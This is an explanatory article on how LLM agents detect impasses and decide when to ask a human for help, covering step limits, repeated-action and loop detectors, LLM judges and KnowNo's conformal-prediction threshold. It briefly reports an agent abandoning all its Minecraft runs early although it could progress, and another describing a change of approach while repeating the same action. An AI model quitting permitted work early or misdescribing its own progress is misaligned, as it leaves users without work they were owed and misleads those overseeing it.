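# When an LLM agent should ask a human for help: detecting impasses, deciding to ask, and writing a question an expert can answer

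## How an agent gets stuck and what a person can add

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Researchers call an agent embodied when it acts in a physical or simulated space, for example as a robot in a kitchen or a player in a video game. Embodied agents often fail, sometimes because they lack information that a person has. An agent that notices this, asks, and uses the reply can finish tasks that it would otherwise retry endlessly. The expert it asks can be anyone who has the missing information, such as where the clean mugs are.

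### Planner, controller and loop

Most of these agents have two parts. The planner, a language model, breaks the task into sub-tasks and chooses what to do next. The controller, which some papers call the performer or executor, carries out each sub-task by moving or manipulating things. A sub-task is small enough for the controller to attempt directly, such as picking up a cup. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the planner writes each sub-task as an action, a quantity and an item, such as "mine three logs", and the controller produces the low-level actions that should get the logs.

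The two components run in a loop. The controller acts, the agent observes what changed, and the planner moves on to the next sub-task or revises the plan. The planner sometimes gets very little information about an attempt. In Lee and colleagues' agent, it receives only success or failure, with no reason. The loop can also be long. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) used a household simulator in which people needed 117 actions on average to complete a chore.

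Reinforcement learning has a model make many attempts, grades each one with a scoring rule, and makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. Researchers have used it to train both controllers and question-asking models.

### The stone pickaxe and the desert

In the game Minecraft, a player starts empty-handed in a world of blocks and gathers materials to make tools. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) uses a small Minecraft task, crafting a stone pickaxe, to separate two kinds of missing knowledge. The agent's planner writes a sensible-looking plan: find stone, mine it, and craft the pickaxe. The plan fails because a player cannot collect stone with bare hands. The agent needs a wooden pickaxe first, and its planner lacks that rule.

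Suppose the agent learns the rule and makes the wooden pickaxe. It may now wander across the surface indefinitely, reporting that it can't find any stone, when there is stone under its feet. This time it lacks a strategy, which is to dig down. The agent breaks no rule of the game and every sub-task in its plan is correct, but the plan leaves out where to look.

Both of these are planning failures. Wang and colleagues contrast them with an execution failure, in which the planner tells the agent to gather wood while it is in a desert with no trees. The controller, which works only from the image on the screen, searches until its time runs out. The planner is partly at fault here too, since no controller could have carried out the instruction at that spot. The remedy still differs, because this agent needs to go somewhere else rather than learn more about wood. Advice to leave the desert helps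 only if some part of the agent can turn the words into movement.

An information gap is a fact, preference or rule that the task requires and the agent does not have, whether or not anything has failed yet. An impasse, which some papers call a deadlock, is a state in which the agent is unlikely to reach the goal through further attempts of its own. The agent on the grass is at an impasse because of an information gap. The agent in the desert is also at an impasse, though its planner may already have the information that trees do not grow there and lack only the agent's location.

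### Four situations that call for different responses

An agent that fails at a sub-task may just have been unlucky. Lee and colleagues count seven sub-tasks in making a stone pickaxe. If a controller succeeds at each with probability 0.95, independently, it completes all seven only about 70% of the time (0.95 to the seventh power). With one retry allowed per sub-task, it completes them about 98% of the time. This kind of failure is a **temporary failure**, and a person can add nothing that a second attempt would not. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability of success on each attempt. For an agent that hits stone with its bare hands, p is zero, so no number of retries will help. Because the agent can't observe p, and an imperfect controller sometimes fails at the right action, Lee and colleagues' agent rules out an action for an item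 only once its failures outnumber its successes by at least two.

An agent can recover from many failures without a person, even when a plain retry isn't enough. When a sub-task fails, Farag and colleagues' agent uses a language model to check whether the sub-task is necessary (the mug it is trying to clean may already be clean), then whether a preparatory step is missing, such as picking up a knife before slicing, and then whether a workaround would do, such as using a different object. With GPT-4o as the language model, the agent completed 31% of household tasks on the harder half of the benchmark, up from 22%. A controller stuck in deep water may also recover without human help. In Lee and colleagues' system, a language model can use the current image to replace the sub-task with a temporary one, "get out of the water".

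At an **impasse**, a person can supply the missing rule or strategy. More reflection by the same model is a poor substitute. Lee and colleagues tested an agent that prompts its language model to revise its beliefs about Minecraft after each failure. It ended with correct requirements for about 40% of 67 items, the same as an agent that never revised anything, because the model tended to repeat its errors. Practice worked better. Their own agent tallies successes and failures outside the model and uses the tally to correct its knowledge. After 400 practice episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in 95% of trials, using a small planner and without asking anyone. It still relied on people to some extent, because it began with three human-written plans, including one for an iron sword, which requires a stone pickaxe to mine the iron. An agent can practice for 400 episodes in a simulator, but usually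 not in a kitchen.

An agent should ask about an **ambiguous instruction** even if nothing has gone wrong. *RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must slice the food item to the right of the cup, where there is both bread and an apple. The robot can slice either one, so retrying won't reveal which the person meant. Only the person knows, and they can tell it in one short answer. On ten ambiguous tasks, the robot planning system *OntoPlan* (2026) reached the goal in eight when a user answered its questions and in one when a fixed automatic reply took the user's place. The sample is small, but the difference is large and comes from the content of the answers.

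On their own, planners mostly guess. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs of real scenes with instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. When several objects fitted the description, such as "move the wooden block" on a table with several blocks, the models held back or asked in only 2.6% of cases. When the object was absent from the scene, they did so in 41.3% of cases.

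An agent can also get stuck because it has been given an **impossible task**. Yeke and colleagues give examples such as putting a keyboard inside a cup and handing over a block without touching it. No information from a person would make these tasks possible, so the person can only change the request or accept that it can't be done. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, places recognising an impossible task at a lower level than noticing missing information in its ranking of skills. This order is sensible because a robot with no arm has no reason to ask which shelf to reach for.

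A task that is impossible for an agent alone is often possible with a person's help. In *Plancraft*, Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2024) made 17% of their Minecraft crafting problems unsolvable by removing key materials from the agent's inventory. The right response is to declare the task impossible, but in a shared world a person could hand over the materials. Liang, Ricci and colleagues point out in *I Can't Help Myself!* that a person can help a robot by giving it information or by performing an action, and some tasks that the robot can't do with any amount of information are easy once somebody opens the door. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues use "unfeasible" loosely, for an action that cannot go ahead without additional steps. When the only mug in view is dirty, their robot asks where it can find a clean one, which makes the "unfeasible" request a matter of missing information.

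An agent can waste time by repeating a hopeless action or by giving up on a solvable task. In *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026), four current agent systems played Minecraft. GPT-6-astra chose to end all 16 of its survival-stage runs from screenshots with most of its time left. On a ten-hour survival task with simpler controls, it scored 7.9 out of 100 when it quit after half an hour, and 43.4 when it used the full ten hours, with the world paused while it thought. It had judged itself unable to finish, but it was able to get much further than it did before quitting.

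### Could a manual or a stronger model replace the person?

Wang and colleagues argue that a stuck agent needs help from a source that can reason about its circumstances, and that for now only a human expert qualifies. Further training on game data could teach the planner that stone requires a pickaxe, but nobody can compile a dataset that covers where and how to search in every situation. A wiki contains the crafting rule, but it can't tailor its advice to an agent that is wandering on the surface with the right tool in hand and needs to dig down. When their agent could ask people for help, its success rate on hard tasks rose from 10% to as much as 82%.

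The distinction is a good one, but Wang and colleagues' conclusion goes further than their evidence. A wiki page could contain the words "dig down". It would lack the diagnosis that leads from "this agent is walking on grass" to that advice, but a capable language model with access to the wiki might supply it. Wang and colleagues did not test such an agent. They compared theirs with an agent that had no help and with one that showed the expert its action log, the unedited record of what it did and what followed.

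A manual can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues gave several agents a correct table of what each item requires and then changed the game's rules. The agents that could not correct the table from experience failed to obtain many items. An expert who had learned the old rules would mislead the agent in the same way.

A more serious objection is that a stronger model may already know both the rule and the strategy. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, and no advice about how to play. Within two hours the team had moved well past the stone pickaxe to iron tools. It killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths, with no human input. A planner that tries to mine stone by hand is weak by the standards of late 2026, so the objection holds for Minecraft's ordinary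 rules.

An expert can still be useful, even in Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues' agents act by writing programs, and their software reports the blocks around them, including those behind solid rock, so they have little need of a strategy for finding the nearest stone. But the same agents fought the dragon for more than seven hours before one of them pointed out that crystals on nearby pillars kept healing it. An experienced player could have told them this in one sentence. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about the game in training, but a model evidently doesn't always bring up a fact it has learned when that fact is needed.

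When they had to play from screenshots with keyboard and mouse, none of Xie and colleagues' four systems fully completed any of the 29 default tasks. Yet two of them passed 77% of the checkpoints in the stage that involves stone tools and food, so missing information about the pickaxe rule was hardly what held them back. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, averaged 30.3 out of 100 on the survival stages this way, but 81.0 when it had text descriptions of its surroundings, simple commands such as "mine this block", and a world that paused while it generated a response. Most of its trouble lay in seeing and moving. A person can do little about that with a sentence of advice and might do better to take over the controls.

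Agents sometimes need information that isn't in any training data. On one of the player-made maps in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, agents died before the fighting began or never found the trigger that starts it, because they had not worked out the rules of an unfamiliar place. Someone who knew the map could have told them. Most questions in a household also depend on local knowledge that no model of any size has learned, such as which drink a person likes or where a family keeps its mugs. This kind of gap is a more lasting reason to ask for help than the kind in the stone pickaxe example.

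### The order of work

Liang and colleagues describe a sequence for robots that ask for help: determine that the robot needs it, choose whom to ask and when and where, choose what to ask and how, and use the answer. Their robot asked passers-by in university buildings for directions, so part of its job was finding someone willing to help. An LLM agent whose expert is already waiting has slightly different tasks. It has to detect that it is stuck or that its instruction leaves something out, decide whether a question is worth the interruption, and write one the expert can answer. The expert may interpret the situation by reading the action log, or an interpreter model, a second language model, may question the expert and write the corrective plan. The planner and controller must then act on the answer. Testing comes last and has to cover the questions the agent failed to ask as well as those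 it asked.

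## Detecting that the agent is stuck

An agent can't observe its own chances of success, so it has to infer an impasse from signs: time has run out, an action has failed several times, or it has returned to the same situation. A detector is a rule that turns such signs into an alarm. A **false alarm** occurs when the agent would have finished the task without help, and it wastes the human helper's time. A **miss** is an impasse that the detector doesn't flag, and the task usually fails as a result.

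### Time limits and failure counts

The simplest detector counts steps and failures. Wang and colleagues give their Minecraft agent a maximum number of steps, s_max, for each sub-task. If the agent exceeds s_max, the sub-task has failed, and the count of consecutive failures, n_fail, goes up by one. The agent then corrects its plan and tries again. It asks for help when n_fail exceeds a threshold, n_max. In their main experiments n_max = 3, so the agent asks after the fourth failure in a row.

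The rule assumes nothing about the cause of the trouble. The agent that lacks the pickaxe rule, the agent wandering over grass and the agent looking for wood in a desert all run out of steps, so the rule catches all three. But it is slow. An agent that is stuck from its first step still uses up more than 4 × s_max steps before it asks. A lower s_max shortens the wait, at the price of failing sub-tasks that simply need a long walk. And because the counter tracks consecutive failures, a success in between starts it again, so an agent that alternates between a hopeless sub-task and an easy one may never reach four. (How high to set n_max depends on what a question costs, which belongs to the decision to ask.)

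### Counting identical actions

A quicker sign of trouble is a repeated action. Agents that work on computers act through tool calls, which consist of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "read file" and the name of the file. A program can check whether two calls are identical using almost no compute.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests run by government AI institutes, defined repetitive action as the same call with the same arguments for three or more turns in a row. On cybersecurity tasks, it occurred in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of five turns. The table compares these rules with those in two software toolkits, documented by OpenRouter and in OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, and in a coding agent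 described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026).

| Detector | What must repeat | Count | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Same call, in a row | 3 | None (it labels finished runs) |
| Fan and colleagues | Same call, in a row | 5 | Reminder to change approach |
| Fan and colleagues | Same failing call, in a row | 8 | End of the run |
| OpenRouter | Same call, turn after turn | 2, 3, 6 | Observe, block, stop |
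| OpenHands | Same action with the same result | 4 | Stuck label |
| OpenHands | Same action with an error | 3 | Stuck label |
| OpenHands | Two action-result pairs in alternation | 6 | Stuck label |
| Bui | Same call, anywhere in the last 20 | 3 | Warning, then a question to the user |

Acting on a shorter streak of identical calls catches a loop sooner but also interrupts more agents that were about to move on. Bui handles this tradeoff in two stages. At the third identical call, the software skips the call and adds a warning to the model's input. If the model ignores the warning and repeats the call, the software halts the agent and asks the user whether to allow the action or break the loop. A user who sees that the repetition is harmless, for example because the agent is waiting for a slow server, can allow it once. However, the user has little information for this decision, because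 they are told only that the agent is repeating an action.

Exact comparison misses an agent that retries a hopeless search with one word changed. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) partly covers this case because it also looks for repeats of the same error and for rereading without an edit. Counting consecutive identical actions also misses longer cycles. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model worked on a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with joints to move, and often repeated sequences of three or more actions. It eventually broke out of these loops but frequently ran out of moves before solving the puzzle. The proposed explanation is that the scene doesn't change when a joint fails to move, so the model gets no new information that might prompt a different choice.

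A robot that repeats an action may still be making progress. For example, repeating "move forward" ten times can take it across the room. Repetition suggests that the robot is stuck only if nothing has changed between the actions.

### The same action in the same situation

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a step as part of a loop if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same observation back, because such a step adds no information. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid searches three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it found as visited. It gets the same coordinates each time, so the second and third searches are wasted.

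Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, decide when an agent gets help by matching the state before an action instead of the result after it. In their system, LoopRoute, a fast decision model called Jev chooses the agent's actions by default. Jev scores a list of permitted actions in one pass without writing out any reasoning, so it uses little compute but is prone to loops. When LoopRoute detects a loop, a large language model takes over for at most two actions before returning control to Jev. Because the helper is a model and not a person, the experiments provide evidence about when to call for help, but not about what a human expert would contribute.

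Before each action, LoopRoute reduces the situation to a **state key**. In household tasks the key contains the agent's location, what it is carrying, where it has found objects, which containers are open, and which commands are available. It leaves out the step number and the history, which change at every step even in a loop and would make every state look new. Let N(k, a) be the number of times the agent has carried out action a under key k. When Jev proposes an action, LoopRoute calls the helper if

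N(k, a) ≥ 2.

LoopRoute lets the agent take the same action twice in the same state. It blocks the third attempt before it runs, so that attempt doesn't use up a step.

An agent that puts three eggs in the fridge one at a time may open the door three times. A rule that counts only actions raises an alarm at the third opening. LoopRoute's rule also takes the state into account. The eggs are in different positions at each opening, so the three states differ and every count stays at one.

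The weak point is choosing which facts to include in the key. If the key includes something that never stays the same, such as an exact position, no state recurs and the detector never raises an alarm. If it includes too little, the detector treats different situations as identical and raises false alarms. Yu and colleagues wrote a separate key for each of their three test environments, and the rules for resetting the counts also differ. In the household tasks, the counts restart when the agent confirms something new or the helper finishes its turn, while in the other two environments they last for the whole task. All three environments provide text descriptions. A robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so using the detector on a robot would first require converting the images into facts that can match.

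### The cool tomato

One of the household tasks is to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then examined the closed microwave, opened it and saw the tomato. The run continued as follows:

| Step | In control | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Jev | Close the microwave | |
| 26 | Jev | Examine the microwave | It is closed |
| 27 | Jev | Proposes to examine the microwave | LoopRoute intercepts |
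| 27 | Language model | Open the microwave | A tomato is inside |
| 28 | Language model | Take the tomato out | |
| 29–34 | Jev | Remaining steps | Task complete |

When Jev worked alone, it was still unfinished at the 100-step limit.

Jev never took the same action twice in a row here, so a rule that looks for consecutive repeats would have missed the loop. A count over the last 20 calls, like Bui's, would have caught it. LoopRoute's detector detected only that Jev was about to examine a closed microwave for the third time with nothing changed. It had no information about what was wrong with the tomato. The language model undid the mistake in two actions, and Jev could do the rest.

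### What happened on 334 tasks

Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 100 cooking games from TextWorld, and 100 tasks from MapReader, in which the agent finds its way to an object and retrieves it. Each run could last up to 100 actions. They tested seven language models as the helper. They also tested two ways of breaking loops without a helper. "Rank" replaces the repeated action with Jev's next-best choice. "Requery" removes the repeated actions from the list and queries Jev again.

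| Success rate | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev with Rank | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with Requery | 82.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| LoopRoute, mean of seven helpers | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model throughout, mean of seven | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

On the first two benchmarks, LoopRoute did about as well as having a language model choose every action. It took 67% less time on ALFWorld and 31% less on MapReader.

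Rank and Requery show that an agent can stop looping and still be stuck. On MapReader, Jev alone made 5,462 moves beyond the repetition limit. Rank and Requery cut these to 42 and 37, compared with 282 under LoopRoute with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as helper. Yet they solved 62 tasks, while LoopRoute solved 97. An agent that is only forbidden to repeat itself does something else unhelpful instead. The same is probably true when coding software reminds an agent to try a different approach, at least if the agent lacks the information it needs to find a better one.

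To test whether LoopRoute won only because Jev got more help, Yu and colleagues compared it with a version that called the helper at random moments. With the number of helper actions matched to within 10%, LoopRoute solved 99% of MapReader tasks and the random version solved 74%. On cooking games, the figures were 86% and 75%. Timing seems to matter, but part of the gap may come from the random version giving the helper one action at a time instead of two. On ALFWorld, the difference was small and the attempt to match helper actions failed.

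The researchers' counts of repetition in Jev's solo runs also allow an estimate of how often the alarm would have been right.

| Jev working alone | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 134 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeated itself and failed | 30 | 61 | 44 |
| Repeated itself but succeeded (false alarm) | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| Failed without repeating itself (miss) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Repetition preceded or accompanied 135 of 137 failures, and 24 of 159 alarms would have been false. This is very good performance for such a simple rule, but much of it is due to the setting. Repeats made up 88% of Jev's steps in failed MapReader tasks. The environments are also small, and an agent that takes 100 steps among a few rooms and objects can hardly avoid returning to an earlier state. In an open Minecraft world, it can walk for hours without doing so.

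Waiting for more repetition did not help. In a small test of 20 further tasks per benchmark, repetition thresholds of one and two gave the same success rates. With a threshold of three, the agent solved fewer tasks on every benchmark, including 12 instead of 16 on MapReader, and needed 975 requests to the language model, compared with 833 for a threshold of two. Adding a confidence score did not improve detection either. When Yu and colleagues also called the helper whenever Jev's reported confidence was below 0.15, ALFWorld requests rose from 230 to 399, but the number of solved tasks stayed at 127.

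A threshold of two suits a helper that can be interrupted freely. In the 60 extra tasks, the language model took over 412 times, or about seven times per task, which few people would tolerate if they were the helper. Seven ALFWorld runs failed even after 8 to 13 takeovers each. This suggests counting the alarms as well as acting on them, because an agent that gets stuck again soon after help needs a different kind of help.

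### Similar reasoning

Most language-model agents write out some reasoning before they act, and a stuck agent often writes the same thing again. A common measure of this repetition is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. Seah and colleagues called reasoning stagnant when the similarity between two successive steps exceeded 75%. They found this in 3.6% of runs by the first of their two models and 55.3% of runs by the second. The first model repeated actions more often than thoughts and the second did the reverse, so the detectors for repeated actions and repeated reasoning evidently catch different things. In one run, the reasoning detector flagged an agent that had said twice, in identical words, that it was giving up.

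The measure can easily raise false alarms or miss real impasses. If an agent writes "I will look for stone near the hill" and then "I will look for stone near the river", the sentences share seven of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 78%. The detector raises an alarm although the agent is about to search a new place. If the agent instead writes "There is no stone here, so I will keep walking" and then "Still nothing useful on the surface; continue exploring", the sentences share no words, so the detector raises no alarm although the agent is making no progress.

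For this reason *The cognitive companion* (2026) treats word overlap as a lower bound on how much an agent repeats itself in meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, suggests comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and treating a similarity above 0.95 as near-repetition. That should help with paraphrases, but it won't help with the hill and the river, because two sentences about looking for stone nearby mean almost the same thing even when the agent's surroundings are different.

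### A language model as judge

The most elaborate detectors have a language model read the recent record and judge whether the agent is stuck. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 label every step in 300 runs of an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. Its instructions covered loops, repeated errors and several steps without meaningful progress. GPT-5.2 labelled each run five times. The researchers counted a step as stuck if at least three passes marked it, counted it as not stuck if none did, and discarded steps marked once or twice. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels. Its input is the current step and up to five before it, and it is small enough to run after every action.

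On runs held back from training, the small model agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time. Of the steps it flagged, 91% were labeled stuck, and it flagged 92% of all the steps with that label. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, not whether the agent could have recovered by itself. Discarding the disputed steps also removed the hardest cases.

One of the labelled runs shows why an agent's own account isn't enough. The agent was trying to enter years in a spreadsheet. At step 46 it noted that it had been clicking on cell A4 without success, decided to change its approach, and tried cell A5. It wrote nearly the same thing at steps 47, 48 and 49, staying in the loop it had accurately described.

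A judge can also check the alarms raised by a simpler rule. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for cutting the cost of coding agents, calls a model only after a rule has flagged a possible loop. The model reads a digest of the last 24 actions and is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as a change in the errors. This should reduce false alarms, but it can't reduce misses, because the judge reads only the runs that the rule flagged.

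For embodied agents, the record may consist of positions. *LLMDR* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to detect deadlocks among simulated robots that have to reach their destinations without colliding. The model checks four steps of each robot's coordinates, together with its goal, for two kinds of deadlock, "no movement" and "wandering". When it finds one, it decides which robots should give way. With GPT-4o as the model, the success rate for 64 robots in a warehouse rose from 16% to 74%.

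The same tests show that false alarms can slow the robots down. On a small map, four robots always reached their goals without help, in 33.2 steps on average. Adding GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge raised the average to 41.3 steps, while GPT-4o left it unchanged. Seo and colleagues conclude that the stronger model is better at telling deadlock from normal movement. That is a reasonable reading, although they did not measure detection accuracy directly.

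Judges remain unreliable, and loops may be a particular weakness. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined how well models identify the step where a failed run went wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did much worse on 53 records of looping than on 257 others. This matters for an agent trying to tell an expert when the trouble started. It doesn't show that models miss loops, because finding where a loop began is harder than noticing the loop.

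### A false alarm and a miss

In Wei and colleagues' example of a run with good progress, the agent has to insert a table into the "Main Results" section of a long report.

| Step | What is on the screen | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The report's title | Scroll down |
| 3 | Sections 1 to 4 | Scroll down |
| 4 | Sections 1 to 4 | Scroll down |
| 5 | Sections 2 to 4 | Scroll down |
| 6 | Sections 5 and 5.1 | Scroll down |
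| 7 | Section 5.2, "Main Results" | Click on the section |

If each scroll used the same arguments, a rule that requires three identical calls raises an alarm at step 4, and one that requires five raises an alarm at step 6, just before the heading appears. A detector that also compares the screen contents raises no alarm, because the view keeps changing. A time limit could still raise a false alarm here, because it doesn't distinguish a long report from a hopeless search. Similarly, a robot that must open ten cupboards to find a mug could exceed s_max before it opens the tenth.

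The Minecraft agent that needs to dig down for stone has the opposite problem. Its run might look like this.

| Step | Action | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk north | A meadow, no stone |
| 2 | Walk east | A river bank, no stone |
| 3 | Walk south | A forest, no stone |
| 4 | Walk east | A beach, no stone |

"Walk east" occurs twice, but in different places. If the state key includes the surroundings, every count stays at one and LoopRoute's rule never triggers a request for help, however long the agent walks. A loop detector treats new states as progress, and this agent reaches a new state at every step. The crude time limit does catch the problem, so an agent in an open world needs one even if it also has a better detector for loops.

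Wei and colleagues describe a related failure, "silent semantic drift", in which an agent opens the wrong page or changes the wrong setting and then carries on sensibly from there. They add a second small model to flag steps where the agent seems to have completed a stage of the task. A stronger model then checks by comparing screenshots from before and after. Completed stages were harder to detect than stuck steps, with F1 scores of 62.0% and 91.5% respectively. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of cases found. Even so, agents with both monitors completed more tasks than agents with either one.

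A more direct approach is to measure progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends choosing a measure suited to the task, such as the number of completed sub-tasks, and raising an alarm when it fails to improve for N steps. Progress is easy to measure in some physical tasks. *Stuck in Place* (2026) studied planners that push a block to a target in simulation, and counted a run as stalled if the block moved less than 5 pixels and turned less than 5 degrees over ten planning steps. In four of the test settings, at least 97% of failures were stalls. During those stalls, the planner's model kept predicting progress while the block barely moved, so progress has to be measured in the environment rather than taken from the agent's predictions.

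A search offers no such measure of progress until it ends. An agent looking for stone in Minecraft may have found none whether it has spent a minute in the right area or an hour in the wrong one. It can, however, count the places it has yet to try. In a kitchen with twelve cupboards, that count eventually reaches zero, and the agent then has good reason to ask where the mug is. On the surface of a Minecraft world, the count never reaches zero because there is always more grass to search.

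### When the first mistake is final

Adjusting the threshold can't prevent every loss in the cooking games, because some actions are irreversible. An agent that destroys a required ingredient, for example, has lost. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each won all 100 games when they chose every action, but each won 83 as helpers under LoopRoute. In each model's 17 losses, Jev took an irreversible action before the model could prevent it.

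A repetition rule cannot detect the loss of an ingredient. The rule triggers when the agent repeats an action in the same state, but the agent destroys the ingredient only once, and doing so permanently changes the state. The two cooking failures without any repetition in Jev's solo runs were losses of this kind. A counter of failed sub-tasks reacts even later.

Breaking loops can increase losses from irreversible actions. Jev alone lost 3 games this way and ran out of steps in 43. With Rank it lost 13 this way and ran out of steps in 21, and with LoopRoute and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it lost 11 and ran out in 2. This is probably because an agent stuck in a loop rarely reaches the stove. LoopRoute still won 83 games, compared with 54 for Jev alone. But when a mistake can't be undone, the agent needs a check before it acts, based on what it doesn't yet know.

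## Noticing missing information before acting

A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal bowl. If the robot picks the metal one, it may damage the microwave or start a fire. A detector that waits for repeated failures would trigger too late. The robot has to notice before it moves that the instruction fits two actions and that one of them could be dangerous.

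The example comes from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system called KnowNo for such cases. A planner can almost always produce a plausible next action. KnowNo adds a rule for when the robot should ask a person first, calibrated to reach a success rate that the user chooses. Much of the later work on asking before acting extends KnowNo or uses it for comparison.

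### Turning the next action into a multiple-choice question

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" gives an unreliable measure of the planner's confidence in that action, because the product shrinks with every extra word. A long description of the right action can therefore score lower than a short description of the wrong one.

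Ren and colleagues avoid this by turning the choice into a multiple-choice question. The planner first writes four different candidate actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The planner then picks the correct option. Because its answer is a single letter, the probabilities of the five letters can serve as confidence scores. For the two bowls, they might be 0.50 for the plastic bowl and 0.46 for the metal one, with the other options sharing the remaining 0.04.

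KnowNo sets its confidence threshold using **conformal prediction**, a statistical method that relies on examples with known answers. Asking whenever the top score is below a guessed threshold, such as 0.9, has no predictable effect on the failure rate, because a model may be right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.9.

### How the threshold is calculated

The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. The researchers collect N example scenes and label the correct option in each. For every scene, they compute 1 minus the confidence that the planner gave to the correct option. This is called the nonconformity score, and it is high when the planner favoured a wrong answer. The threshold q̂ is the quantile of these scores at level

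⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In other words, one sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. In a new scene, the **prediction set** contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂. If it contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains more than one, the robot asks the person to choose among them.

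Suppose there are nine calibration scores: 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. With ε = 0.2, the position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q̂ is the eighth score, 0.55. Options with a confidence of at least 0.45 stay in the set.

| Two highest confidences | Prediction set | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.46 | Both options | Asks |
| 0.80 and 0.15 | First option only | Acts |
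| 0.40 and 0.35 | Empty | Asks |

This works because, if a tenth scene of the same kind is added, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. There is therefore at least an 80% chance that its score is among the lowest eight, and so no higher than 0.55. In that case the planner's confidence in the correct option is at least 0.45, and the option is in the set. The robot then either carries out the correct action or offers it to the person.

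This argument holds even if the planner's confidence is inaccurate. A poor planner produces high nonconformity scores during calibration, which lowers the confidence an option needs to be included. The sets become larger, so the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E, the planning success rate stayed at 87%, above the target of 85%. But the share of kitchen scenes in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

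The number of examples limits how strict the target can be. With ε = 0.05, the formula uses the tenth score, but nine examples give only nine scores, so the robot would have to include every option and always ask. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They also tightened the threshold slightly, to be 99% sure that the guarantee held for the particular examples they had drawn.

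### Tasks with several steps

In a longer task, what the robot observes at each step depends on its earlier actions, so the steps can't count as independent examples. Errors also accumulate across steps, as with the seven sub-tasks of the stone pickaxe.

Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating the whole task as one example and scoring it by its least confident step. If the planner gave the correct actions confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the sequence gets 0.6, and its nonconformity score is 0.4. They compute the quantile from these sequence scores and apply it at every step. If the least confident step meets the threshold, all the others do too, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

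They tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences. The person liked healthy food such as eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the planner's instructions included only some of these preferences. The target success rate was 75%. They compared the method with a simpler one, Simple Set, which added options in order of confidence until their total confidence passed a fixed level. They tuned that level so that both methods had the same planning success rate.

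| Method | Task success | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.38 | 0% | 0% |
| Simple Set | 0.72 | 72% | 100% |
| KnowNo | 0.74 | 58% | 92% |

KnowNo nearly doubled the success rate and came very close to the target. It also asked the person for help in more than nine out of ten trials, a high rate for a task that involved sorting only three objects. Many of the questions were unavoidable because the researchers had withheld preferences that the robot needed. A robot that already knew those preferences would presumably ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce the number of questions by further training the planner to produce smaller prediction sets.

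### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the calibration scenes. A threshold set on tidy kitchen counters might not work in a garage. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this assumption is less plausible when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. The success rate is also an average over all scenes. If microwaves are rare in the calibration data, a robot could succeed 85% of the time overall and still choose the wrong bowl in most tasks that involve a microwave.

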